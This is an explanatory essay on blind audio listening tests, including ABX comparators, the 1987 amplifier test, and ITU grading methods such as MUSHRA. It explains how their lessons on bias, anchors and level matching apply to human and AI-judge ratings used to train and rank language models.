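# Blind listening tests in audio and what they teach about human rating of AI outputs

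## The dispute over blind listening tests, and how people rate AI outputs

In a blind listening test, people compare audio equipment or recordings without knowing which one is playing. In a double-blind test, the person running the test doesn't know either. Since the late 1970s, engineers, equipment reviewers and psychologists have used these tests to find out whether products that measure almost alike also sound alike, and they have argued for about as long over whether the tests can answer that question. To get trustworthy judgements, they learned to match loudness, hide the products' identities, use trained listeners, run enough trials and include planted checks.

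People who build artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on human judgements. They ask people to compare or grade AI systems' answers, then use the results to train new systems and rank finished ones. These raters read instead of listening, but they can be biased, tired, careless or unqualified in much the same ways as listeners.

### What the audio world disagreed about

An amplifier takes the weak electrical signal from a record or CD player and makes it strong enough to drive a loudspeaker. Ideally it changes nothing else. Engineers check this by measuring frequency response (how evenly the amplifier treats low and high notes), distortion (what it adds to the signal) and noise. By the 1980s, as Ian Masters wrote in Stereo Review (1987), these measurements rarely showed more than minute differences between amplifiers, although prices ran from a couple of hundred dollars to many thousands.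 Many enthusiasts still said they heard important differences. There were similar disputes over CD players, speaker cables and recording formats. People disagreed partly about the equipment and partly about whether experienced listeners, some of whom reviewed equipment for a living, could hear what others could not.

The ABX test, which is at the centre of the argument, predates it. W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, described the test under that name in 1950. A listener hears sound A, sound B and then X, and says whether X was more like A or B. Munson and Gardner wanted to make the results of hearing tests less variable.

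The hi-fi version began in a club, the Southeastern Michigan Woofer and Tweeter Marching Society. Carlstrom recalls in *ABX Double Blind Comparator* that two members, Arny Krueger and Bern Muller, argued in November 1976 over whether amplifiers sound different, and agreed that a double-blind test could settle it. On 7 May 1977 Krueger lectured on a switching device he had designed, and the club ran its first three double-blind tests. Carlstrom credits the invention jointly to Krueger and Muller.

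An early version had one button, which picked A or B at random. Listeners struggled to identify the sound without being able to play the two known ones for comparison, so the designers added a button for each. Switching from A to B then caused a brief gap in the sound, while switching from A to X caused one only if X was B, so listeners could tell what X was from the gap. The designers solved this by inserting the same 50-millisecond gap at every change.

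Carlstrom and five partners sold comparators from 1980 to 1987 as the ABX Company. In *High-Resolution Subjective Testing Using a Double-Blind Comparator* (1982), David Clark, an engineer and one of the company's founders, described the unit, proposed standards for matching the two components before a test, and suggested statistics for analysing the answers.

### The 1987 amplifier test

Clark also ran the most famous of these tests. The editors of Stereo Review asked him for an amplifier comparison that people who believed amplifiers sound different could not easily dismiss. He recruited 25 listeners, some who said they heard differences ("Believers") and some who doubted them ("Skeptics"), and had a Believer conduct the Believers' sessions. The amplifiers ranged from a $220 Pioneer receiver to a $12,000 pair of Futterman vacuum-tube amplifiers, and Clark matched their levels to within 0.05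 decibel. Before the blind part, all but three listeners signed a form accepting the conditions as adequate.

The listeners first heard each amplifier knowing which it was. Almost everyone noticed differences at this stage, including the Skeptics. One listener said the Futterman had the "sweetest top end", and another found the Pioneer "a little shrill". The listeners then chose the pair of amplifiers that seemed to differ most and tried to tell the two apart blind, usually over 16 trials. They could either work the switch themselves on the ABX comparator or have an operator swap the cables by hand behind a screen.

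They made 772 choices. Guessing would give about 386 correct answers, and Masters reported 388. The scores by amplifier pair, printed with the article, add up to a slightly different figure:

| Pair | Correct | Choices | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint and NAD | 30 | 48 | 63 |
| Futterman and Hafler | 28 | 48 | 58 |
| Futterman and Pioneer | 114 | 212 | 54 |
| Futterman and Levinson | 106 | 204 | 52 |
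| Hafler and NAD | 63 | 128 | 49 |
| Levinson and Hafler | 40 | 84 | 48 |
| Futterman and NAD | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Pioneer and Levinson | 4 | 16 | 25 |

The correct total is 399, or 51.7 percent, not 388. This still doesn't support the Believers, since guessing would produce 399 or more a little under one time in five. No single listener or pair of amplifiers stood out either. Eight Skeptics scored 74 out of 128 on the Futterman and the Pioneer, a result expected from guessing less than one time in twenty, but later sessions with the same two amplifiers produced 40 out of 84. Masters counted three apparently significant results among 92 analyses, fewer than the four or five expected by chance.

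One accident during the sessions is as informative as the totals, because it showed that this panel, in this room, could hear at least one kind of difference. At one point the answers began to come very quickly, until a listener asked about the phase of the amplifier connection. The phase was wrong, and once the operators had corrected it and restarted the test, the listeners found the test difficult again.

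Masters concluded that the question was resolved only for these amplifiers under these conditions, and that another group might behave differently. Clark added that "random scores can never prove that all amplifiers sound alike".

### The two positions

Writers who trusted the blind result are often called objectivists. A blind test takes away the listener's knowledge of which amplifier is playing but leaves the sound unchanged. If the listener can then no longer hear a difference they reported before, objectivists argued, it must have come from knowing the amplifier's price, brand or appearance. Many objectivists had experienced this themselves. E. Brad Meyer, an audio writer in Boston, told *Stereophile* magazine in 1985 that people had built comparators because they heard differences and wanted to identify them faster. Many of those differences proved inaudible once level and frequency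 response were equal, which "came as an unpleasant surprise". Objectivists also accepted that some differences are audible. In a 1986 letter to *Stereophile*, Clark listed things that blind tests had shown people can hear, including small amounts of distortion and differences between CD players and between phono pickups.

Subjectivists, who trusted long and attentive listening, replied that besides hiding which equipment is playing, a blind test gives listeners a task, a score to worry about and a series of short extracts to remember. In *The Stereo Review Controversy* (August 1987), Rothstein argued that people come to know a sound by living with it, as a concertgoer knows a hall, and that quick switching relies on short-term memory, which he considered weaker. He compared a trained listener to a chess player who can memorise a board at a glance because the position means something. In a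 1994 essay for *Stereophile*, its editor John Atkinson described the strain on a listener who guesses that X is A, looks for evidence, and hears the switch go over before finding any.

Atkinson had a personal reason for his doubts. In the late 1970s he failed to tell a Quad amplifier from two others in a blind test, drew the objectivist conclusion, sold his expensive amplifier and bought the Quad. In *John Atkinson sets the stage*, he called this "the biggest mistake of my audiophile career". He came to believe firmly that the amplifiers sounded different, but his story isn't evidence that he heard a difference, because he knew which amplifier he owned.

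Harvey Rosenberg, the maker of the Futterman amplifier, had more specific complaints. In a letter printed as Stereophile's *Why Amplifiers Sound the Same*, he said that he had warned Clark that the loudspeakers used in the 1987 test were an improper load for his design, and that nobody had measured how well the panel could hear. The loudspeaker complaint is weaker. Clark chose them partly because they are hard to drive and may expose an amplifier's faults, and an amplifier driving the wrong load ought to be easier to pick out. The complaint about the panel's hearing is fair. The phase error answers it only in part, since a reversed connection may be much easier to hear than any difference between two good amplifiers.

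Both sides accept that listeners report differences when they know what is playing and mostly stop when they don't. They disagree about which condition misleads listeners. One way to find out is to test whether listeners can detect a difference known to exist, and *Flying Blind* (1997) reports such a trial. Members of two audiophile clubs received a box that either distorted the signal or passed it on unchanged, and they could not reliably say which kind they had. In a later experiment, subjects who had 45 minutes of training and an ABX switch reliably heard distortion of 4 and 2 percent on music and 0.4 percent on a test tone. Because they had both the training and the switch, the result doesn't show which helped, but it is evidence against the idea that switching makes listeners less sensitive. In the 1987 test, listeners also did no better in long sessions than in short ones, or with hand-swapped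 cables than with the comparator, though none of them had weeks to get used to an amplifier.

Atkinson supplied the other useful evidence in 1989, when he ran a blind test of two amplifiers at a hi-fi show, with more than 500 visitors making seven judgements each. In *John Atkinson scratches his head*, he reported a small but real audible difference, which over half of the visitors could not hear reliably. He found a likely cause in the amplifiers' frequency responses, which differed by up to 1.5 decibels in places with the loudspeakers in use. Subjectivists could say that a blind test had at last found amplifiers that sound different, while objectivists could say that an ordinary measurement shows the difference.

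On this evidence, the claim that blind conditions hide real differences looks weak, though a short test with untrained listeners can still miss a small difference. Les Leventhal, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, defended blind testing because it removes even the biases that nobody has thought of, but he warned that the usual tests had too few trials and could miss small differences. Most of the controls that audio testers later adopted address objections like his.

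### How people rate AI outputs

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better, or a grade given to one. Most often, the rater sees a request with two replies side by side and picks the better one, sometimes adding how strongly they prefer it. Alternatively, the rater grades a single reply on a scale, such as 1 to 5, either overall or for a quality like accuracy.

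Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives every answer a score $r$, and a standard formula turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person picks the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The developer then tunes the language model to write answers that score highly. Whatever swayed the raters, good or bad, therefore shapes these answers too, most of which no person reads.

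Public rankings use the same kind of choice. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. The operators fit a formula like the one above, with one score per model instead of one per answer, and rank the models by score. A simpler summary is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which people prefer a given model's output.

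Developers buy many of their ratings from contractors, who recruit general crowd workers for everyday requests and physicians, lawyers or programmers for specialised ones. Users supply more ratings by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two replies during a conversation. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can train on the result of that check instead of human ratings. AI models also now do a lot of routine grading. Human preference matters most for advice, explanation and style, where no such check exists. Developers also use human ratings to judge how well an AI grader works.

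### Discrimination, reliability, agreement and validity

Suppose people in a study grade answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. The question is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" One answer is "1989". Another is two polished paragraphs that give the year as 1991. Maria, one of the participants, gives the short answer a 2 and the long one a 5.

Maria gave a 2 and a 5 to two answers that differ, so she has shown discrimination. A colleague who gives every answer a 3 shows none. If Maria sees the same two answers a month later and gives them the same grades, she is reliable. If Tom, working separately, also gives them a 2 and a 5, the two raters are in agreement. The ratings do well on all three standards but lack validity, which means measuring what one set out to measure. The study was meant to measure accuracy, and Maria and Tom were grading polish. Hiring more raters who make the same mistake will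 only make the wrong result look more certain.

Reliability and agreement are easy to calculate from the ratings alone. Assessing validity requires a fact from outside the ratings, in this case that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Clark's listening test had a correct answer built in, because X was always one of the two amplifiers, and the comparator could show the answers at the end of each round.

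Raters of AI outputs seldom have such an answer key, because they are asked which of two answers is better. The ABX system, as Masters put it, finds "differences, not preferences". Most audio disputes concern a difference that may be inaudible, and a score of 50 percent suggests that listeners could not hear it. Two AI answers differ visibly, for example in length, in the use of a table, or in whether they decline to help. A win rate of 50 percent between two systems may mean that raters found them equally good, but it may just as well mean that half of the raters wanted brevity and half wanted detail, or that most of them clicked without reading.

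## Choosing whether raters detect a difference, grade a fault or state a preference

Testers can ask listeners whether two sounds differ, how bad a fault is, or which sound they prefer. Each question needs its own procedure, because answering one may not answer the others. A listener may tell two loudspeakers apart every time but like them equally, or prefer one while finding both poor.

### Detecting a difference

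In an ABX test, the comparator picks X at random for each trial, and listeners can replay all three sounds as often as they like before answering. They don't have to describe the difference or even feel sure that they heard one. A score well above half shows that they could hear a difference, but not how large it is or which sound is better.

A same/different test is simpler. The listener hears two sounds, which are identical in about half of the trials, and says whether they were the same. There is less to remember, but response bias can distort the answers. Suppose a listener hears no difference and says "different" 80 percent of the time. They will be right on 80 percent of the pairs that differ and wrong on 80 percent of the identical pairs, so their score on the differing pairs alone would be misleading. This bias can't arise in ABX because "different" isn't a possible answer.

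The share of correct answers depends on the procedure as well as on the listener's hearing, as de la Prida, Larrosa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for Homogeneous and Standardized Methodologies for Perceptual Testing*, point out. Take a listener who knows two sounds, one slightly brighter than the other, and can name either of them correctly 69 percent of the time when it plays alone. On the standard statistical model of such tests, called signal detection theory, the same person would be right 76 percent of the time when hearing both sounds and picking the brighter one. In an ABX test, they have to work out which of A and B is brighter and also whether X is the bright sound or the dull one. Their answer is correct if both judgements are right or both are wrong:

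$$0.76 \times 0.69 + 0.24 \times 0.31 \approx 0.60$$

In a same/different test they have to name two sounds separately, and again two errors cancel out:

$$0.69 \times 0.69 + 0.31 \times 0.31 \approx 0.57$$

So the same listener scores 76, 60 or 57 percent. De la Prida and colleagues recommend reporting d′ ("d-prime") instead, which is the distance between the listener's average impressions of the two sounds, divided by how much those impressions vary from one hearing to the next. In this example, d′ equals 1 whichever test the listener takes. The example also shows that a listener with moderate ability scores close to guessing in ABX, so detecting that ability takes more trials.

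### Grading a fault against a known original

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes procedures for testing codecs, the programs that compress sound for storage or transmission. The obvious standard for a codec is that its output should sound like its input.

For faults that are barely audible, engineers follow ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), which they know as BS.1116-3. The listener can play three sounds. A is the original, labelled as such. B and C are the original again and the codec's version, in random order. The unlabelled copy of the original is the hidden reference. The listener grades both B and C against A, in steps of a tenth, on this scale:

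| Grade | Difference from the original |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Imperceptible |
| 4.0 | Perceptible, but not annoying |
| 3.0 | Slightly annoying |
| 2.0 | Annoying |
| 1.0 | Very annoying |

The analyst then subtracts the hidden reference's grade from the codec's. A listener who gives the hidden reference 5.0 and the codec 4.2 contributes −0.8. If they mistake one for the other and swap the grades, they contribute +0.8. Someone who can't hear the fault will average near zero over many trials, so the analyst can tell from the grades who was guessing.

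This procedure measures detection and severity together, but it can't register an improvement because listeners must treat any difference from the original as an impairment. A program that removed the hiss from an old recording would lose marks even if every listener preferred the result.

Most of the working rules in BS.1116 deal with the limits of memory and attention. Excerpts last 10 to 25 seconds. The listener can switch between them almost instantly, because the ITU considers memory for sound unreliable beyond the short term. A fade of about 40 milliseconds prevents clicks. A session lasts no more than 20 to 30 minutes, or about 10 to 15 trials, and the break after it should be at least as long. The order is random, because if everyone heard the same sequence, nobody could separate its effect from that of the codecs. Before the test, listeners practise on the material, preferably in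 small groups where they can discuss the faults they hear.

### Grading many versions on one screen

When codecs compress sound heavily, as those for early internet radio did, everyone hears the faults, but it is hard to judge which codec's faults are worse. BS.1116 is poorly suited to this because listeners compare each codec only with the original, so all of the codecs sound poor and the differences between them may disappear.

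ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or BS.1534-3, describes a test usually called MUSHRA, for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". All the versions of an excerpt appear on one screen, with a button for the labelled original and a button and a slider for each unlabelled version. The unlabelled versions include the hidden reference, which is a copy of the original, and at least two anchors, which the tester makes by filtering the original. One of the two required anchors has nothing above 3.5 kilohertz, so it sounds roughly like a telephone call. The other has nothing above 7 kilohertz and sounds less muffled. The sliders run from 0 to 100 through five equal bands labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent.

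Each excerpt lasts about 10 seconds, and listeners can switch freely among its versions. Most listeners form a rough impression, then sort the versions, then grade them. They know from the instructions that at least one version deserves 100, because the original is among them. The ITU recommends no more than 12 versions at a time.

The hidden reference marks the top of the scale, and the anchors mark known points lower down. A score of 60 means little alone, but a reader can interpret it if the 7-kilohertz anchor scored 45 in the same test. The reference and anchors also help the tester find listeners who aren't hearing the faults or aren't trying. The scale still isn't absolute because, as ITU notes, listeners grade each version partly by comparing it with the others on the screen.

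### Stating a preference

A loudspeaker test usually has no original to compare with, because a recording makes no sound until some loudspeaker plays it, so testers ask people which loudspeaker they prefer. Koehl and Paquier (2008), in *Loudspeaker sound quality*, had 48 listeners, mostly sound engineers and students of sound engineering, compare four loudspeakers in pairs, hidden behind a screen. Listeners moved a slider towards the loudspeaker they preferred, and moved it further the more they preferred it. The slider ran from −1 to 1, and each loudspeaker's score was the sum of its results against the other three.

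One loudspeaker lost to the other three, which listeners rated about equally overall. The order depended on the music. Loudspeaker C beat D on a song with guitar but lost to both B and D on solo piano. Loudspeakers in the two central positions also scored higher than those at the sides, and position had nearly as strong an effect as the loudspeaker itself. Koehl and Paquier had planned for the effect of position by using all 24 possible arrangements equally often.

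They also tested the rule about short excerpts, which Rothstein and other subjectivists disliked. In one session, listeners heard five seconds from each loudspeaker in turn. In another, they heard 30-second excerpts and could switch loudspeakers or replay any part whenever they wanted. With loudness matched, the two sessions gave equivalent results. This is some evidence that short excerpts don't change what people prefer, though 30 seconds is far less than a month of living with a loudspeaker.

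None of these scores can show whether any of the four loudspeakers is good, because the best of them would come first even if all four were terrible.

### How rating scales mislead

Grades on a fixed scale do not reliably avoid this problem, because the same grade can mean different things in different tests. Raters tend to spread their grades over the whole scale, whatever range of quality the test contains, an effect called range equalising. Uneven gaps in quality between systems cause a related distortion. If a test contains one poor system and four good ones that barely differ, raters tend to exaggerate the small differences, as though the five systems were evenly spaced.

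A small example shows the effect of range equalising. Suppose system R deserves a 4 on a five-point scale. In the first test, its companions deserve 1, 2 and 5. In the second, the two weak systems have gone and a newer one that deserves 4.5 has joined. Raters who stretched their grades completely would give the worst system in each test a 1 and the best a 5. Suppose real raters go a third of the way, so that a system deserving $q$ receives the grade

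$$g = \tfrac{2}{3}\,q + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + 4 \times \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}\right)$$

where $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ belong to the worst and best systems in that test.

| System | Deserved grade | Grade in first test | Grade in second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | absent |
| Q | 2 | 2 | absent |
| R | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 4.5 | absent | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 5 |

R hasn't changed, but it has dropped from "good" to "fair", and its distance from T has doubled.

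A speech system's average grade can fall by more than a point when listeners hear it only alongside other good systems. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a large test in which listeners had graded 187 sources of speech, mostly computer voices, from 1 to 5. They had new listeners grade only the best half, then had others grade the best quarter, eighth and sixteenth. One system lost 1.28 points when it was graded with just the other ten top sources. Nobody in the original test had given any sample from these 11 sources a 1, but many listeners in the new test did. Because the listeners had changed too, the narrower range of quality may not explain the whole drop. But the systems that ranked lowest in each new test lost the most, as you would expect if listeners spread their grades to fill the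 scale. High grades were still more common than low ones, so listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality.

The narrower test also separated the top 11 systems better. It found reliable differences between 25 of the 55 possible pairs, while the original test found only two. A tester who wants to distinguish systems of similar quality should therefore leave out the weak ones, and accept that the rest will get lower grades than they would if the weak ones were included.

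Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a program that reads text aloud. Its developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018, but later studies gave it 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The studies differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but part of the fall is probably due to listeners rating Tacotron 2 alongside better systems in the later studies.

MUSHRA's anchors reduce the problem but don't remove it. In two experiments designed to expose these biases, MUSHRA results shifted by up to 22 percent, which range equalising and uneven spacing could explain. Listeners' moods and expectations and the look of the equipment also bias audio tests, and all the biases together can produce errors of up to 40 percent of the scale. Zielinski (2016) concludes in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* that all such methods are inherently relative,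 and advises against using the label printed beside a number, such as "good" or "fair", to interpret it.

### Rating synthetic speech

Computer-generated speech is an AI output that people judge by ear, so its testers have used both absolute grades and direct choices for years. The usual absolute grade is the mean opinion score. Listeners hear one sample at a time and grade it from 1 to 5, and the tester averages the grades.

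Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, tested which rating method gives more consistent results when repeated. They repeated 40 comparisons between speech systems at Google using two methods. In one, listeners heard both systems and said which was better and by how much. In the other, listeners graded each system in a separate test, and the researchers subtracted one average from the other. The correlation between original and repeated results was 0.975 for direct comparisons (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.835 for subtracted grades. When the researchers looked only at rank order, the two methods' margins of error overlapped. The correlation for subtracted grades rose to 0.945 when the researchers paired systems at random, because such systems usually differ more in quality. Direct comparison is therefore most useful for systems of similar quality, such as successive versions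 of one product.

Comparing every system with every other becomes impractical as their number grows. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, proposed a compromise in which listeners grade one system at a time, always beside the same original and the same anchor. Researchers can add systems later without changing what the earlier ones were compared with. In tests with paid online listeners, the results were mostly close to those of ordinary MUSHRA. With four similar codecs, the two methods never differed by more than 0.53 points out of 100. Mean opinion scores were less sensitive, and in one test of high-quality codecs they couldn't distinguish any codec from the one ranked next to it.

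MUSHRA-1S ranked two codecs differently when the anchor changed. With a low-quality anchor, it placed the codec Stablecodec below another, ESC, and did so again in a second run, although ordinary MUSHRA did not. With a better anchor, both methods placed Stablecodec ahead. Lechler and Balić couldn't fully explain the reversal, but they recommend choosing an anchor just below the range of quality under test. Keeping the anchor fixed makes grades from different rounds comparable, but it can still influence those grades, as any other sample played alongside can.

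The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is considering MUSHRA-1S for testing machine-learning additions to Opus, a widely used codec. The working draft, *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* (Lechler and Wojcicki, 2026), combines it with two other procedures. In one, listeners grade how much worse the codec made recordings that already contain noise, echo or several people talking. In the other, a rhyme test of intelligibility, they hear a word and choose between two that differ in one sound, such as "veal" and "feel".

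Lechler and Wojcicki include the rhyme test because a codec that generates speech can produce the wrong sound in a clear, natural voice, and a listener without the original might give it full marks. In their example results, how the codecs compared depended on the test. Plain Opus at 9,000 bits per second scored 56 for quality on clean speech, and Opus with an enhancement program called NoLACE scored 85. In the rhyme test they scored 89 and 90, a difference within the margin of error. A machine-learning codec called DRED, using about a tenth as many bits, scored higher than plain Opus on clean speech, 62 to 56, but lower on noisy and echoing speech, 2.7 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

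### Which procedure suits AI answers

Since two AI answers usually differ visibly, a developer would learn little from a detection test. It could help with a narrower question, such as whether users would notice if a cheaper version of a model replaced the original. A tester could show readers several answers from model A, several from model B and several from X, which is either A or B. One answer from each wouldn't be enough, because a model's wording changes each time.

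Raters can grade faults against an original only when there is a known correct output. Transcribing a recording or copying figures out of a document nearly meets this condition. A request for advice has many good answers, so a rater who counted every departure from a reference answer as a fault would give low grades to some of the best ones.

Translation lies in between. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, included a human reference translation from English into German among the machine translations, much as an audio tester includes a hidden reference. Professional translators scored it slightly better than GPT-4's version under three rating methods, though under one the gap could easily have been chance. Unlike a recording, which can't sound more like the original than the original does, a machine translation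 can be better than the human reference. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the human reference may no longer be the best translation in such a test.

For most AI answers, then, the choice is between paired preference and absolute grades. Song and colleagues compared the two using the same texts and the same translators. In the first method, translators saw one translation at a time and marked each error and its severity. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about equal. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed as follows:

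| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low with all three methods, and simply choosing between translations hardly improved it. Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw both translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, they marked it in both 68 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when they worked on one translation at a time. All three methods ranked the systems almost identically. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it produced more ties. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the one-at-a-time ratings came from 2023 and the others from 2024, so the translators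 had gained experience in between.

Studies of other material mostly favour comparison too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, both by choosing between pairs and by grading them. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from paired choices (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from grades (0.70). They made about twelve times as many choices as grades, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged picture captions faster and agreed more when they compared them than when they graded them.

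*EvolvR* (2025) reports that raters agreed more on the difference between two stories' scores than on the scores themselves, for five of six qualities. But the raters had graded each story separately, and the researchers subtracted the scores afterwards. If Maria scores every story a point lower than Tom, subtraction removes their disagreement even though neither compared the stories. The result shows that much of the disagreement is about how to use the scale, which is a good reason to use comparisons, but it doesn't show that people judge stories better in pairs.

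Comparing answers can also draw a judge's attention to the wrong thing. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), researchers added an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, to one of two answers. This changed which answer came out ahead in 35 percent of cases when judges compared the two, but in only 9 percent when they gave absolute scores. The judges were AI models, so the figures may not hold for people, but a plausible explanation applies to both. A judge who must choose between two equally accurate answers will look for something else to decide by, while a judge who grades them separately can give both the same score.

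Showing raters more answers at once brings back the problem that a grade can depend on the other answers beside it. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest text counterpart to MUSHRA. Raters see several translations of one document together, mark the errors in each, and grade each from 0 to 100 percent. In a trial with 12 models translating English into Japanese, this took less time and gave less noisy results than rating translations one at a time. Zouhar and colleagues describe the grades as absolute, but experience with MUSHRA gives reason to doubt that a translation would get the same grade if it were shown with translations from 12 better models.

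The other items in a set don't always shift an item's grade in the direction that range equalising predicts. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges graded the same answer beside other answers that were all correct or all wrong. One judge, Mistral-7B, gave it a higher grade beside correct answers, while others gave it a lower one. A tester therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming a direction, and has to keep the other answers the same or vary them at random.

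Paired choices avoid disputes over what a rating of 4 means, but they can't show whether an answer is good enough to use. The reward-model formula has the same limitation because it uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves its predictions unchanged. A 70 percent win rate can occur between two excellent systems or two dangerous ones, and it will rise if the developer picks a weaker opponent.

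Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining the methods. They used the paired choices to put the paintings in order, then used paintings whose grades the experts had agreed on to place that order on the five-point scale. Adding these reference paintings reduced the average difference between two standard ways of turning choices into scores from 0.28 points to 0.16.

A developer choosing between two versions of a model can do something similar. Raters would choose between the two versions' answers, with a tie allowed, and separately grade a sample of answers for accuracy or safety. Each batch of grading would include the same few anchors, such as an answer with a known factual error and a correct but clumsy one. If the anchors' grades change between months, the raters or the other answers in the batch have changed, and the developer shouldn't treat a similar change in the model's grades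 as progress.

Some of the audio rules need adjusting for text. Readers can look back at an answer, so they don't need to switch between answers within milliseconds, but both should stay in view. Length still matters. In Song and colleagues' side-by-side tests, translators agreed most on the shortest passages. ITU advises grading only one quality per trial because several questions at once overload listeners. Rating forms that ask for accuracy, tone, safety and helpfulness together may overload raters in the same way.

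## Matching loudness before comparing sound

A difference in volume can spoil the result, whichever procedure a tester chooses. In an ABX test, a listener who notices that amplifier A is slightly louder than B can identify X every time, even if the amplifiers are otherwise identical. In a preference test, the same listener may choose the louder amplifier and praise its bass. Loudness is then a nuisance variable, a property that affects ratings but isn't what the tester wants to measure. Audio testers control for it by level matching, which means measuring the two sources and setting them to the same loudness before anyone compares them.

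### Decibels, and why louder can sound fuller

Engineers express differences in level in decibels (dB), which describe a ratio. For two voltages $V_1$ and $V_2$,

$$\text{difference in dB} = 20\log_{10}\frac{V_2}{V_1}$$

A difference of 0.1 dB means one voltage is about 1.2 percent higher than the other. At 0.5 dB it is about 6 percent higher, at 1 dB about 12 percent, and at 6 dB about double. Perceived loudness grows more slowly than voltage. *The Role of Compression in the Subjective Evaluation of Music Quality* (Borup and Zabbal, 2014) gives the rule of thumb that an everyday sound has to rise by 10 dB, a little more than three times the voltage, before it seems twice as loud.

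The ear is less sensitive to bass than to middle frequencies, especially at low volume. On the equal-loudness curves in the 2003 international standard, a 100-hertz bass tone needs about 64 dB to sound as loud as a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 dB, a gap of 24 dB. To match a 1,000-hertz tone at 80 dB, it needs about 92 dB, a gap of only 12 dB. Turning up the volume therefore increases the loudness of the bass more than that of the middle frequencies, and a listener may notice a fuller sound rather than a louder one.

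Other qualities change too. Bouska, in *In Double Blind testing, is louder perceived as better?*, quotes a 1990 paper by the psychologist Alf Gabrielsson, who concluded that raising the level usually makes music seem fuller, more spacious and nearer, and also sharper and brighter. But the extra sharpness could count against a recording that is already harsh.

A small mismatch in level changes the bass only slightly. Between the two points above, an increase of 28 dB at 100 hertz adds as much loudness as 40 dB at 1,000 hertz, so raising everything by 0.5 dB lifts the bass only about 0.2 dB more than the middle. The curves describe single pure tones and are at best a rough guide to music. Still, they explain the effect of turning a volume knob better than the effect of a half-decibel error. If such a small error misleads people, it is probably because everything is a little stronger and they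 are listening for something other than volume.

### The smallest difference listeners notice

Most measurements of the smallest level difference people can hear use pure tones. For a 1,000-hertz tone, the average across six studies was 0.9 dB when the tone was 50 dB above the quietest audible level, and 0.6 dB when it was 70 dB above. In *Difference Limen for Level of Music*, Davies measured this limit for music played over loudspeakers in a room. Listeners heard an excerpt at two levels and said whether they noticed a difference. A computer adjusted the difference based on each answer until it had found each person's limit to within half a decibel.

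The limit was lowest (1.5 dB) when the music played at a moderate 65 dB, and rose to 2.1 dB at 70 and 80 dB. Listeners seemed to do better with a rock track (1.4 dB) than with Mozart (2.6 dB), but between four and seven people completed each part, too few to rule out chance. All were acousticians or acoustics students experienced in such tests.

These figures probably overstate how large a mismatch must be to affect an ABX test. Davies asked whether people noticed a difference, so anyone who said yes only when sure would seem less sensitive than they were. An ABX listener has to choose even when unsure, can switch back and forth at will, and may be more sensitive than average.

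In 1982, Clark collected the smallest differences that anyone had heard in ABX tests. jcx explains the resulting graph in *The State of the Flagships*, a discussion on the headphone forum Head-Fi. Each curve shows how much two components' outputs can differ at each frequency before someone is likely to hear it, with separate curves for differences that cover a narrow or a wide part of the range. Listeners are least sensitive to differences at the extremes of bass and treble and in narrow bands, and most sensitive to differences in overall level, which affect every frequency together. Clark proposed using the curves as matching standards, so that the differences between two components fall below all of them before a test for any other kind of difference.

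### Whether louder sounds better

Listeners who can detect a difference in level won't necessarily prefer the louder sound. Yet hi-fi enthusiasts often repeat that 0.2 dB is enough to create a preference. On the forum of the music-software company Roon, Suedkiez (2024) quotes a passage saying that people "almost universally consider louder audio to sound better", even when the difference is too small to notice consciously. The passage cites no experiment for the figure. A contributor to loudspeaker maker Axiom Audio's forum says that research found the same for undetectable differences below 1 dB, but doesn't name the research or remember how it defined "better". Bouska searched for published evidence and found only anecdotes about salesmen who turn up the more expensive model.

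The 0.2 dB claim therefore lacks a controlled source. It could still be true, because people forced to choose can do better than chance while feeling that they are guessing, and an unnoticed difference might affect their preferences in the same way. But the claim is a conjecture, and a better reason for testers to match levels closely is that a listener may be able to hear the mismatch.

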